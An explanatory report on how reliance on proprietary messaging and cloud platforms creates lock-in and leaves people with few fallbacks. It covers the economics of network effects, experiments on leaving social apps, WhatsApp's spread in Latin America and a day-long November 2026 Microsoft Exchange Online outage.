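# Dependence on proprietary communication platforms and the loss of alternatives

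## What is the worry, and what does a message depend on?

Most personal, commercial and official communication now runs through devices, apps and cloud services that a small number of companies own. In Britain, 94% of adults used an online service to call or message someone in 2022, according to *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a technical report from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Many of these services, including WhatsApp, are proprietary platforms, meaning that the owner alone decides who may use them, how they work and what may connect to them. The term also covers devices such as the iPhone.

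Older channels mostly let people on different services reach each other. A customer of one telephone company can ring a customer of any other, and someone with a Gmail address can write to someone whose employer runs its own mail server. A Signal user, by contrast, cannot write to a friend who has only WhatsApp. The ability to exchange messages across services is called interoperability. It usually rests on an open standard, a published set of technical rules that anyone may use to build a compatible service.

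The worry is that people who rely on proprietary platforms lose their other ways of communicating, and then have few options when a platform fails or its controller shuts them out. The Brookings commentary *Zoom is now critical infrastructure. That's a concern* raised an early version of this worry after the video-call company Zoom had an outage of more than three hours in August 2020. By then, teaching from elementary school to graduate school relied on Zoom. The commentary argued that banks and phone networks fail too, but no single company dominates those markets, so one company's failure leaves most customers unaffected. Rival video services existed, but few organisations would pay for a second licence they might never need, just as few people carry two phones on two networks in case one goes down.

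The Brookings author attributed Zoom's hold to a network effect, the rise in a service's value to each user as more of the people they want to reach join it. The details in the piece (hours spent learning the software, licences that universities had already signed) are better described as switching costs, which are what a user loses in money, time, data or contacts by moving to another service. Either can produce lock-in, a state in which users stay with a service they would leave if switching costs were low or if others left too. People can reduce lock-in by multi-homing, or using two or more competing services at once. A second service may then also serve as a fallback, a channel or procedure for when the usual one is unavailable.

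### The layers beneath one message

A WhatsApp message to a friend across town depends on at least eight layers between the sender and the recipient, and a problem in any of them can stop it.

| Layer | Who or what can stop the message there | Is there an open standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The grid operator, or a storm that brings down the lines | Yes, for the supply, which is no help when the supply stops |
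| Handset | The maker, by locking the device or ending support | In part: radios and charging ports follow common rules |
| Operating system | Apple or Google, through updates, permissions and notifications | No common one, though much of Android's code is public |
| App store | Apple or Google, by removing the app | No |
| App | The messaging company, by changing or withdrawing it | Yes, but the largest services do not use one to connect with each other |
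| Account | The messaging company, by suspending the user | None that lets a user carry an account from one big messenger to another |
| Cloud servers | The messaging company or the firm that rents it computers | Yes for the basic internet protocols, less so for each cloud firm's own products |
| Network operator | The mobile or broadband company, or a government that gives it orders | Yes |

Open standards are strongest in the top and bottom rows. In the middle rows, from the operating system to the account, companies mostly set their own rules.

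A message depends first on electricity, because everything else it relies on needs power. A phone has its own battery, but the mast it connects to may not last as long. Ofcom found that about 20% of British mast sites have backup power for at least an hour and 5% for at least six hours. In a power cut of up to about an hour, around two thirds of the population could still make an emergency call, partly because phones can use any available network for emergency calls, though not for ordinary messages. Roughly 90% of British power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, so an hour of backup covers only some of them. Ofcom's guidance to network companies sets no fixed number of hours for mobile masts, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes, but it expects about four hours for the street cabinets of fixed networks.

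The next three layers often belong to one company. The iPhone is a familiar example of a closed device, a phone or computer on which the maker, not the owner, decides which software can run. In June 2026 Apple removed Max, Russia's state-backed messenger, from its App Store and cut off the app's push notifications, the alerts that tell a user a message or call has come in. Apple cited sanctions without specifying which, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026). Russia's digital minister put the number of affected iPhone users at more than 20 million. Max kept working on phones that already had it, but the company behind Max had to advise users to open the app from time to time to check for missed messages and calls. The network, the servers and the app were all working, but Apple controlled a chokepoint, a point in a network from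 which its controller can deny service to others.

Two months later, Apple used the same power on a much larger international service. Mendes (2026), in *Telegram briefly pulled from the App Store over child sexual abuse material*, reported that the messenger briefly disappeared from the store in multiple countries. Combs (2026), in *Telegram's Durov says 'extortionists' pushed Apple to remove messaging platform*, reported that Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, complained that Apple had acted before contacting his team. Many people would think Apple's reason a good one, and any assessment of the worry has to allow that a company can also use this power against serious abuse.

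Standards for chat apps exist. One of them, XMPP, allows federation, in which many independently run servers form one network by following a common standard. Federation is optional, and Nottingham observes in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), written for engineers who write internet protocols, that many of the largest XMPP services chose not to federate, which kept their users inside a single system. The account is a separate point of control. Several big messengers identify users by phone number, so a person whose phone company takes away their number can lose their messaging account too.

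Few users notice the cloud layer until it fails. When Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, went down on 20 October 2025, DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) listed Snapchat and Duolingo among the services affected. Signal, a messenger with a reputation for independence, also had serious problems. heise online's *No realistic alternative* reported that Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, responded to surprised users by arguing that there was no realistic alternative to the big cloud companies. Amazon's servers were a shared dependency, meaning a component on which several apparently separate channels rely, so that its failure stops them all. Someone who kept Signal as a fallback for Snapchat would have had problems with both on the same day.

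A message depends, finally, on the network operator, which can block a service, slow it down or tamper with its traffic. Encryption hides the content and makes it harder to single out one service's traffic, Nottingham notes, but an operator can still prevent the communication. Governments rely on network operators when they order an internet shutdown, a deliberate disruption of internet access or of particular services. Russia has throttled WhatsApp and Telegram and made civil servants, schools and state companies move to Max, a domestic replacement, according to Channels Television's *Apple Removes Russia’s State-Backed Messenger From App Store* (2026). Russian iPhone owners therefore had the foreign messengers degraded by their own government, and then had Max's alerts disabled by Apple, an American company.

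### Dependence, concentration and control

Complaints about "Big Tech" tend to treat three different conditions as one. Digital dependence is reliance on electronic networks, whoever runs them. Concentration means a few providers serve most users. Private control means an owner can refuse service or change the terms as it likes. The three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

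A power cut shows dependence on digital technology separately from dependence on any one company. It stops both a WhatsApp message and an email between two home-run servers, and would do so even if a thousand small firms shared the messaging market. A cut cable has the same effect. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption severed the only submarine cable linking Tonga to the rest of the world, and switching apps would not have restored the connection. Nottingham calls failures of this sort "qualitatively different" from the problem of a gatekeeper. Engineers typically deal with a single weak component by spreading its work over several, but this may not change who controls the system.

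Email is concentrated even though anyone may run a mail server and the rules for connecting one are public. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *They Will See Johnny's Message*, traced the mail servers behind a list of the million most popular web domains. Their counts imply that, of the 508,116 domains with usable results for incoming mail, Google receives mail for about 29% and Microsoft for 20 to 22%. Together they receive mail for roughly half the domains, but the counts do not measure people or messages. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) cites figures for 2017 to 2021 that put Google at 28.5% and Microsoft at 10.8%. The samples differ, so Microsoft's apparent doubling is weak evidence of a trend.

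Even when email is concentrated among a few large hosts, users have more freedom than they do on a proprietary messenger. A company that owns its domain name can move its mail from Google to another host and keep every address. A person with a gmail.com address cannot keep it after leaving Google, but can open an account elsewhere and still write to the same people. This freedom is limited because spam defences have made it laborious to run a mail server, and when a very large host decides that a small server's mail is unwanted, the server's operator has little recourse, according to Nottingham.

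The Amazon outage is harder to classify. Whittaker took it as a warning about putting the world's "nervous system" in the hands of a few players. The National (2025) also reported the opposing view, from a reader-written note beneath a US senator's call to break up Big Tech. According to the note, Amazon accounts for about 30% of the web, and many services went down because they had followed the bad practice of relying on a single Amazon region. Both points can be right. A service that runs in several regions is safer from a local fault, but it still has one supplier. Large cloud operators generally use the same code and a common control system across regions, so some faults can reach every region at once. A smaller supplier isn't necessarily more reliable, though. Nottingham grants that a big operator's resources may keep a service up more of the time, while its size makes each failure worse.

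Hosting is concentrated well beyond one company's customers. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) found that Cloudflare is the top website host in every country studied except Japan, where Amazon leads. This finding covers websites, and messaging services may buy their hosting differently.

A remedy for one of these conditions may do nothing for another, so it matters which one someone is worried about. Batteries at phone masts help in a power cut, but not when an app store removes a messenger. If Signal hired a second cloud company, it would be better protected from a fault at Amazon, but Apple could still delist it. A law requiring messengers to interoperate would not keep their users connected in a long blackout. A state can also control a platform. The Russian state backs Max, and the lack of a profit motive does not help users whom the state shuts out.

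### The 2026 expert report

*When digital systems fail* (2026) is the broadest recent statement of the worry. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, published it in May with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and Sciences Po, a university in Paris. It argues that across sectors "analogue skills and fallback options have disappeared or are no longer tested", so manual methods often cannot take over when systems fail at scale. The United Nations' press release for the report, *Digital risks* (2026), makes the milder claim that offline alternatives "are not always available anymore".

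The UN agencies' names on the cover make the report look more official than it is. Sciences Po's Technology and Global Affairs Innovation Hub wrote it, with Jan Verlin, an associate professor in Lyon, as lead author. He worked with a panel of 12 senior experts, including the two co-chairs, from bodies such as Ofcom, the European Space Agency and the World Food Programme. Master's students also took part. The report has not had formal peer review, and the panel's participation does not commit ITU's member states to the findings.

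The panel also did not measure anything. Its method was "co-creation", in which the experts discussed hazards and past failures and used them to build three scenarios: a solar storm, a heatwave and a break in undersea cables. The numbers in the scenarios are illustrative, including the 34% rise in emergency response times during the hypothetical heatwave. In the cable scenario, health workers and administrators discover that they no longer know how to manage without the internet. This is the panel's informed expectation, so it cannot serve as evidence for the thesis. The summary's most prominent statistic, that knock-on effects cause up to 89% of digital disruptions from natural hazards, comes from outside research on storms and floods and has no bearing on skills.

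The report's scope is also narrower than the worry about platforms. It deals with unintended physical failures in power grids, submarine cables, satellites and data centres, and doesn't cover app stores, suspended accounts or the market power of messaging companies. In the terms above, it is mainly about digital dependence, with some attention to the geographic concentration of data centres. It recommends resilience, the ability to keep essential functions going during a disruption and to recover afterwards, which includes maintaining analogue skills. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, called the next crisis "a matter of when, not if" when he made the case again in Euronews' *Outages and digital pandemics* (2026) on 30 November, during the first Global Digital Resilience Forum in Dubai.

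### The argument in four steps

Put together, the concerns about platforms and the concerns about lost fallbacks make one argument:

1. Leaving a dominant platform is costly, so people stay on it.
2. Platforms fail, or someone cuts their users off, and each time many people are hit at once.
3. Meanwhile the alternatives that people have stopped using decay, or their operators close them.
4. So people have the fewest options when they most need one.

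The Brookings commentary argues for the first two steps as they apply to a single company. The ITU report argues for the third step and a version of the fourth as they apply to infrastructure generally. Evidence for the first two steps is not evidence for the last two, or vice versa. For example, a survey showing that people feel stuck on WhatsApp would not show that they have forgotten how to use a radio.

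Step 3 can also be true without step 1. People may give up a landline because a mobile phone suits them better, and the landline network will shrink even without lock-in. Lock-in matters more afterwards, when users would like to use several services but find that their friends, schools and employers are all on one.

The fourth step needs the most care, because it follows only if the failure in step 2 and the losses in step 3 affect the same people at the same time. Someone with WhatsApp, Signal, email and text messages still has three channels after a fault at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, but may have none after a day without electricity. "Fewest" is also a comparison with the past. A household in 1985 might have had one telephone line and the post, and a household today can have more channels than that even when its favourite app is down. The argument is strongest where the new channels share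 a dependency that the old ones lacked, and where nobody has maintained the old ones.

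## Why is it hard to leave a communication platform?

Leaving a messaging app is hard because of switching costs and network effects, even though deleting it takes a few seconds and its rivals are usually free. Switching costs fall on the individual user, who may leave behind years of chats and photographs, customers who know only that account, and the familiarity of knowing where everything is. Network effects add to the difficulty because a user cannot use a new messenger to reach people who have not installed it.

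Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, argue that either switching costs or network effects can tie customers to one firm, but only where rival products are incompatible. Telephone networks are compatible, so their strong network effects don't tie customers to one telephone company.

### Ten friends and two apps

Suppose ten friends all use one app, and each values it at £1 for every other friend on it, so each gets £9 of value. Then a rival appears that is worth £2 more in itself, perhaps because it carries no advertising. If all ten move, each gets £11. Someone who moves alone gets £2 and gives up £9. So nobody moves, although all ten would be better off if everyone did.

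A friend gains by moving only once four of the others have moved. If *k* of the other nine have already moved, a friend who follows them gets £(*k* + 2) and a friend who stays gets £(9 − *k*), so moving is better only when *k* is more than 3.5. The first person to leave is £7 worse off at that moment, the second £5, the third £3 and the fourth £1. The fifth gains £1, and the remaining five each gain more.

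Economists call this a coordination problem. The group can settle on either app, depending on what each friend expects the others to do. Farrell and Klemperer point out that taking turns can solve the starkest cases in theory. If ten friends choose one at a time and in the open, the tenth will certainly follow nine who have moved. The ninth knows this, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier friend, so the first can safely move. A group chat is unlikely to meet these conditions. Friends can also put off deciding, and most of them belong to other groups that are staying where they are.

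Individual switching costs can keep people on a platform even if they could all agree to leave. Suppose each friend who moves also loses chat history worth £3. Even if everyone moves, each ends up with £8, which is less than the £9 they started with, so discussing the move won't help. A tool that transferred their old messages would help, but it does little for lock-in caused by a lack of coordination, where the friends need a way to move together.

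Multi-homing, or using both apps at once, offers another way out. A friend who keeps the old app and adds the rival still reaches the other nine and gains the rival's £2, but loses £1 to storage and the bother of checking two places. Her total of £10 beats £9 whatever the others do, so all ten install the rival without taking a loss or trusting anyone else to follow. Each can then delete the old app, save the £1 and end up with £11.

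This works only if the second app costs less than the £2 it brings and someone can enjoy that £2 before her friends arrive. A better photo editor is useful to one person on her own, but better encryption protects only the messages sent through the new app, so the first person to install it pays £1 for nothing. If the £2 benefit grows in proportion to the number of friends on the rival, adding the app is worthwhile only once five others have added it. That is still a coordination problem, but a much milder one, because an early adopter risks £1 instead of £7.

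A group can use multi-homing to leave one platform and end up just as dependent on the next. Once the friends delete the old app, they are back to a single channel with no fallback. Keeping both apps would cost each of them £1 in ordinary times, and they have no reason to pay it unless they expect an outage or a ban.

### Do inferior standards really persist?

The example assumes that the rival is better. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether markets get stuck with the worse product. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In the model, random events can lock the economy into a path that is not necessarily efficient and is hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

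The famous case is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) used in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* to show how this might happen. The inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop the metal typebars of his early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that avoided the jamming were appearing. Then touch typing was invented, and its inventors adapted it to QWERTY from the outset. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers switched to QWERTY, which had become the standard by the mid-1890s.

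David compared the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back and add another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. If the feedback is strong enough, one colour's share approaches 100%, but nobody can predict which colour at the start. He concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the faster Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

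Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Their popular version of the case, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), accepts that the past influences the future but rejects the stronger claim that markets lock people in to choices that no longer make sense. Later work has mostly favoured them. In 1998 West reported a test in which eight experienced QWERTY typists typed common pairs of letters on both keyboards. Dvorak was 4.0% faster, far below the 20–40% in the Apple advertisements that David quoted. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concluded that QWERTY was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have found in 1873. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products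 in a laboratory in 2009 and found no examples, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards, since a 4% gain may never make up for the weeks of slow typing needed to achieve it. But the keyboard is a poor guide to messaging. A typist today can change layout alone in a settings menu and everyone can still read what she writes, whereas a person who changes messenger alone can no longer write to the people who stay on the old one. The keyboard dispute is also about whether the winning product is worse, and the worry about platforms doesn't depend on that. Even if WhatsApp were the best messenger ever made, its users would still have a problem if it failed or its owner shut them out.

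Farrell and Klemperer take a position between the two camps. They accept that firms may compete hard for a market that only one of them can win, by offering early customers low prices and other bargains. In the simplest models this works as well as ordinary competition, but they argue that more often it works less well. Competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first and then "tips" to monopoly, after which new firms find it hard to enter. A firm that already has the users tends to profit from incompatibility, so Farrell and Klemperer think such firms probably seek it too often.

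### What the experiments measured

The theory does not give the size of these effects, but researchers can estimate them by asking people how much money they would need to give up a platform, and sometimes paying them to do it. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X in two waves, one in 2021–22 and one in late 2023. In the first wave, participants named their four closest connections on a platform and four others, then ranked all eight by value. In the second, they chose between keeping a platform for a month and taking various sums to deactivate it. The researchers offered to carry out the choices of one in every hundred participants for real money, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

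On average, people wanted $101 to give up Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. Aral and colleagues then estimated how much of this value came from a user's direct connections. The share was highest on Facebook, at 23.7% (about $24 a month), and lowest on X, at 8.1% (about $6). The model explained little of the variation between people, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular user.

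The shares are smaller than the theory alone might suggest because people also use these platforms for things other than keeping up with friends, including news and strangers' posts. Some of these other uses also depend on a large user base. None of the four platforms is mainly a messenger. On a service meant only for reaching people one knows, direct connections must account for nearly all of the value, as they do in the example of the ten friends.

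Aral and colleagues also found that people value a connection more if they are linked to the same person on another platform. They suggest that users may want a backup in case one platform goes down, or may use each platform for different things. A simpler explanation is that people connect on several platforms with those they care about most. Either way, users are more likely to have a second channel to close friends than to other contacts.

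Aral and colleagues measured how much users would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared leaving alone with leaving together. In early January 2025 the US government was about to ban TikTok, and nobody knew whether the ban would take effect. The researchers recruited 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 and assigned each of them one other app: Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat. Participants stated the smallest payment they would accept to give up the assigned app for four weeks in each of three situations: TikTok stays available, the participant alone gives up TikTok, or the whole country loses it.

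To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that they would select one in ten for a real offer and draw its price at random. Any of those selected whose stated minimum was below that price could then deactivate the app and receive the full amount. Participants who overstated their minimum risked missing an offer they would have wanted, and those who understated it risked having to accept too little.

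If someone wants more money to give up Instagram after losing TikTok, they are using Instagram as a substitute for TikTok. The table gives the percentage of participants who valued the other app more in the first situation named minus the percentage who valued it less.

| Other app | Leaving TikTok alone, against keeping it | National ban, against keeping TikTok | National ban, against leaving alone |
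|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | +13.9 points | +48.1 points | +25.0 points |
| YouTube | +24.4 points | +41.8 points | +16.0 points |
| Snapchat | −0.7 points | +14.8 points | +15.5 points |

People use Snapchat mainly to message friends. On average, it is no substitute when only one person leaves TikTok, and becomes one only when everyone else has to leave too. In a follow-up survey of 601 users, the expected arrival of friends mattered most for Snapchat, while the expected arrival of video creators mattered most for YouTube. This is close to the ten-friends example, in which the value of an alternative depends on whether other people are going there.

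The participants were young iPhone owners, and most stated valuations without acting on them. Of the 55 people selected to deactivate an app, 60% agreed to take part, and 76% of those complied. Bursztyn and colleagues also followed more than 800 University of Chicago students who agreed as a group to limit their use of TikTok and Instagram for two weeks. The students spent 86% of the time they cut on other social apps, compared with 9% to 41% in earlier studies of people who quit alone. The Chicago study is weaker evidence because it had no randomised control group, but it supports the same conclusion.

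### When the owner makes leaving harder

A platform can be hard to leave even when its owner behaves well, but the owner can also make it harder, as Apple may have done with its green message bubbles. Messages between iPhones normally travel through iMessage, Apple's own service, and appear in blue. Messages to and from Android phones appear in green, and for years they also lacked features such as typing indicators and high-quality photos. Apple fixed many of these faults in September 2024 when it adopted RCS, a newer standard for text messages, but it kept the colours.

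Bursztyn, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) surveyed 476 American students for *Non-User Utility and Market Power*, and about 90% thought green bubbles carried a social stigma. Most Android users (79%) and most iPhone users (66%) would have preferred blue bubbles for everyone. The researchers then asked 402 students with iPhones how much they would need to be paid to have their own messages appear in green for four weeks, with nothing else about the phone changed. The average was $49. A control group, who only had to upload a screenshot and receive a weekly text, wanted $18. The difference of about $31 is an estimate of what the colour alone was worth to them.

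This part of the experiment relied on participants believing that a setting could turn their iMessages green. No such setting exists, and the researchers, who call this "borderline deception", told participants afterwards. In a further test without this deception, they offered 468 students who owned iPhones and were thinking of buying a new phone a choice between an iPhone 16 and a Google Pixel 9 plus $150, to be settled by lottery. Among those asked to imagine that a US government lawsuit against Apple had ended with green bubbles still in place, 15.8% chose the Pixel. The share was 7.3 percentage points higher among those asked to imagine that the lawsuit had got rid of green bubbles.

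Apple's managers understood that messaging kept people on iPhones. In 2016 its head of marketing forwarded to the chief executive an email with the line "moving iMessage to Android will hurt us more than help us". The government later used the email in its lawsuit. Still, green bubbles are a mild form of lock-in. They affect status, mostly among young Americans, but the messages still arrive. Roughly three-quarters of the students still chose the iPhone with green bubbles gone.

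### How WhatsApp took over in Latin America

*WhatsApp in Latin America* (Pereira, 2026), a review of research on the region, reports that 99% of smartphone users in Brazil have WhatsApp. People use it to book doctors and order food as well as to talk to their families. WhatsApp started without any of these advantages, and SMS, the network it displaced, already reached every mobile phone.

WhatsApp first spread in South America largely because of price. Phone companies there charged a relatively high price for texts and calls, while WhatsApp offered much the same service free to anyone with an internet connection. It ran well on cheap Android phones, which still make up about 84% of mobile devices in South America, against 43% in the United States. It also found a new user's friends automatically from the phone numbers saved on the handset, which removed most of the effort of switching. Trying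 it carried almost no risk because people could keep using SMS alongside it. In Argentina, the number of SMS messages fell by about 94% between 2013 and 2020.

Phone companies then helped WhatsApp spread. Mobile data was expensive in the developing world, where one gigabyte cost between 2.7% and 7% of a person's monthly income depending on where they lived, according to figures cited in Gizmodo's *How WhatsApp Swallowed Half The World*. Operators that were losing calls and texts to free apps began making deals with them. Some stopped counting WhatsApp towards a customer's data allowance, a practice called zero-rating, and others sold bundles of selected apps at a fixed price.

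Zero-rating removes the escape that multi-homing would otherwise offer. In the ten-friends example, adding the rival app made sense because it cost £1 and was worth £2. If the old app uses no paid data and the rival does, the rival might cost £3. Someone who adds it then ends up with £8, compared with £9 from using the old app alone. People on tight budgets therefore have good reason not to use the rival, even if it is better and free to download.

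It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. Pereira calls zero-rating a key factor, and cites fieldwork in Brazilian favelas where it was crucial in getting people on to WhatsApp and Facebook. In Gizmodo's account, though, the operators made their deals only after realising that they could not compete with free messaging. This order suggests that high SMS prices drove WhatsApp's early growth and zero-rating helped to keep rivals out. Nobody has compared similar places with and without the deals, which would settle the question. WhatsApp is also on about 90% of phones in Israel, a much richer country, so poverty and data prices cannot fully explain its spread.

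The same history is evidence that network effects do not make a communication service permanent. SMS reached every mobile user in the region and ran on an open standard, yet it lost most of its traffic within a few years. People leave an established network when the new one is much cheaper and they can try it without giving up the old one. A challenger to WhatsApp would find it harder to attract users because WhatsApp is already free. Gizmodo's reporter described being tired of trying to get cousins in Israel to use any other app and finding each time that it was not feasible.

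### Are there substitutes after all?

Many people use several apps. In the TikTok experiment, 94% of participants also used Instagram, 96% YouTube and 74% Snapchat. Network effects do not always produce a single winner. In *Debunking the Myth of Network Effects*, Farronato describes how Rover, the largest American pet-sitting platform, bought its main competitor, DogVacay, in 2017 and closed it. Owners and sitters gained from having more people in one place, but many DogVacay users left rather than stay with Rover, and the losses offset the gains. Farronato concludes that several platforms can coexist if people's tastes differ enough.

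Her explanation for the departures is also relevant to messaging. Owners often wanted the same sitter as before, but the move made that person harder to find, and having more sitters to choose from did not make up for that.

A US court has examined whether people have alternatives to Meta's services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, accused Meta of holding a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market that it said included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The decision depended on whether a firm that controlled Facebook and Instagram could profit by making them slightly worse, or whether too many users would spend their time elsewhere. The judge found that they would go to TikTok and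 YouTube, and including those apps in the market brought Meta's share below the level of a monopoly.

He gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who was Meta's expert witness. List tracked 6,000 people's phones and paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. The group cut its use by about two-thirds. List then compared each app's share of the freed time with its usual share of phone time. Among people who cut down on Facebook, Instagram took four times its usual share, TikTok 2.7 times, YouTube 2.1 times and Snapchat 1.9 times. Data from India, which banned TikTok in 2020, were consistent with these results. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while a comparison group built from other countries showed no change.

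The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). TikTok experiments like the one above don't clearly help the FTC. Bursztyn and colleagues found that studies of people who quit alone understate how readily users would move between social apps if everyone moved.

The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concerns how people spend their time and attention, so it doesn't settle whether they can leave a platform without losing touch with each other. The court found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content, and 7% on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube supply just as well. Meanwhile, people have moved their conversations into private messages. Both sides agreed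 to leave WhatsApp out of the market, so the judge never had to decide what could replace it.

Time is also a poor measure of how much a message matters. "Running late, please pick up the children" takes five seconds to send, but if the app is down, neither an hour of YouTube nor a messenger the other parent doesn't have is a substitute. Entertainment apps can replace one another because almost any good video will do, but two people can message each other only if they use the same service or services that connect.

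This makes the multi-homing figures less reassuring. If 74% of people had a given second app, the figure for Snapchat among the young TikTok users, and had installed it independently, two people would both have it about 55% of the time, and all ten members of a group chat only about 5% of the time. Friends copy one another, so the true figures would be higher, but a group still needs one fallback app that all its members have. Email is an open standard and ought to fill this gap, but in Paraguay in 2021, according to Pereira, only 45.4% of internet users used email, while 97.6% used instant messaging.

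People who leave a platform are probably least likely to lose touch with close friends and relatives, since they tend to have each other's phone numbers and to be connected in several places. Ties that exist on only one platform are most at risk, such as a patient's link to a clinic that takes bookings through WhatsApp, or a customer's link to a shop whose address they have never needed.

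## What happens when a platform breaks down?

In November 2026, organisations in more than 70 countries lost their email for most of a day. They all used Exchange Online, the mailbox and calendar service in Microsoft's office software bundle, Microsoft 365. The outage is a useful test of the claim that platform failures affect many people at once, partly because email is supposed to be the open alternative to proprietary messengers.

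### How one software fix stopped the email

Users connect to Exchange Online through a layer of gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a fix on these servers that contained a latent defect, one that had no effect until a server came under heavy load. Processes would then queue for the same locked resource until the whole server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. In *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, Constantin (2026) reported that Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines and missed the defect. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

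In its final report on the incident, Microsoft (2026) says three conditions together set off the defect on 12 November: some of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from the chat and video-call app Teams had moved onto the gateway, and North America was at its busiest time of day. The company regards this combination as normal and says it would have done no harm without the defect. The preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before, whereas the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

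As a safety measure, Teams can use either of two separate gateway systems. About 15 hours before the outage, a problem made it switch to the one that carried Exchange Online, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The switch kept Teams running, but it also made both services depend on the same gateway.

When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's systems automatically sent its traffic to the healthy ones. This is normally the right response, but heavy load had triggered the defect, so each failure made the next more likely. If 100 servers share the load equally and 14 fail, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than usual. With half out, each carries double, and with 80 out, five times as much. Heaton (2026) reports in *Email stopped for a day* that more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America stopped responding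 in under two hours, and that the failure reached every region. Microsoft separates its capacity into units to keep a fault within one region, but this separation failed too.

Engineers received a high-priority alert at 16:20 UTC and took about three hours to work out that the overload came from missing servers, not increased demand. Restarting the servers did little good because the waiting traffic overloaded each one as it came back. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't reverse one that was months old. At 07:20 the next morning, the engineers began installing an update that restored the earlier code, and brought the servers back in batches, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

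Microsoft said the Exchange Online outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, though some customers got their email back sooner. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reported that his organisation was without email for nearly 18 hours.

Many other services had problems on the same day, including file storage, security software, the Copilot AI assistant and a printing service. Microsoft could move Teams and its file-storage services, OneDrive and SharePoint, off the broken gateway, but not Exchange Online, for what it called "scale reasons". Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people, so many offices still had a fallback from the same company. They were somewhat lucky, since Teams had been using the same gateway.

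### What people did without email

People switched to the telephone for much of their work. Some firms rang their customers and partners (Kerner, 2026, *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*), and British schools asked parents to phone instead of writing. Some Japanese workers went back to fax machines (Udinmwen, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage forces Japanese workers back to fax machines*). Most businesses said their core systems were still running, although trading and administrative work slowed in places (CNA, 2026, *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth*). The telephone worked because it did not depend on Microsoft's gateway. That isn't true everywhere, since Microsoft also sells a service that runs a company's telephone system through Teams.

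A British minister said that the outage did not affect calls to 999 or the NHS advice line. Elsewhere it disrupted police emergency calls and court operations, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026).

The worst reported harm occurred at a German theme-park hotel, where a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into the swimming pool on 13 November. The monitoring system detected the fault and emailed a warning to staff, but according to Heaton it never arrived. Chlorine gas escaped, paramedics checked more than 15 people, and five went to hospital. People who notice that their email is down can phone instead, but nobody was waiting for this message, and the monitoring system had no other way to send it. The hotel needed the system to send a text message or sound a siren as well.

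Email's open standards helped only a little. An organisation that owns its domain name can move its mail to another host, but moving thousands of mailboxes takes planning, and nobody can do it in an afternoon while the old host is unreachable. The standards helped more with delivery. A mail server that can't deliver a message normally keeps it and tries again, and during the outage Microsoft extended its retry period from 24 to 48 hours. All the queued business mail eventually arrived. Some messages to personal mailboxes that nobody had used for more than 30 days bounced, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

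Criminals also took advantage. On 13 November, Microsoft's researchers saw a large wave of fake outage notices that threatened to delete held messages unless the reader clicked a link, which probably led to a site for stealing passwords. This kind of fraud is easier when the usual channel fails, because people then expect odd messages from unfamiliar senders.

### Meta in 2021 and Amazon in 2025

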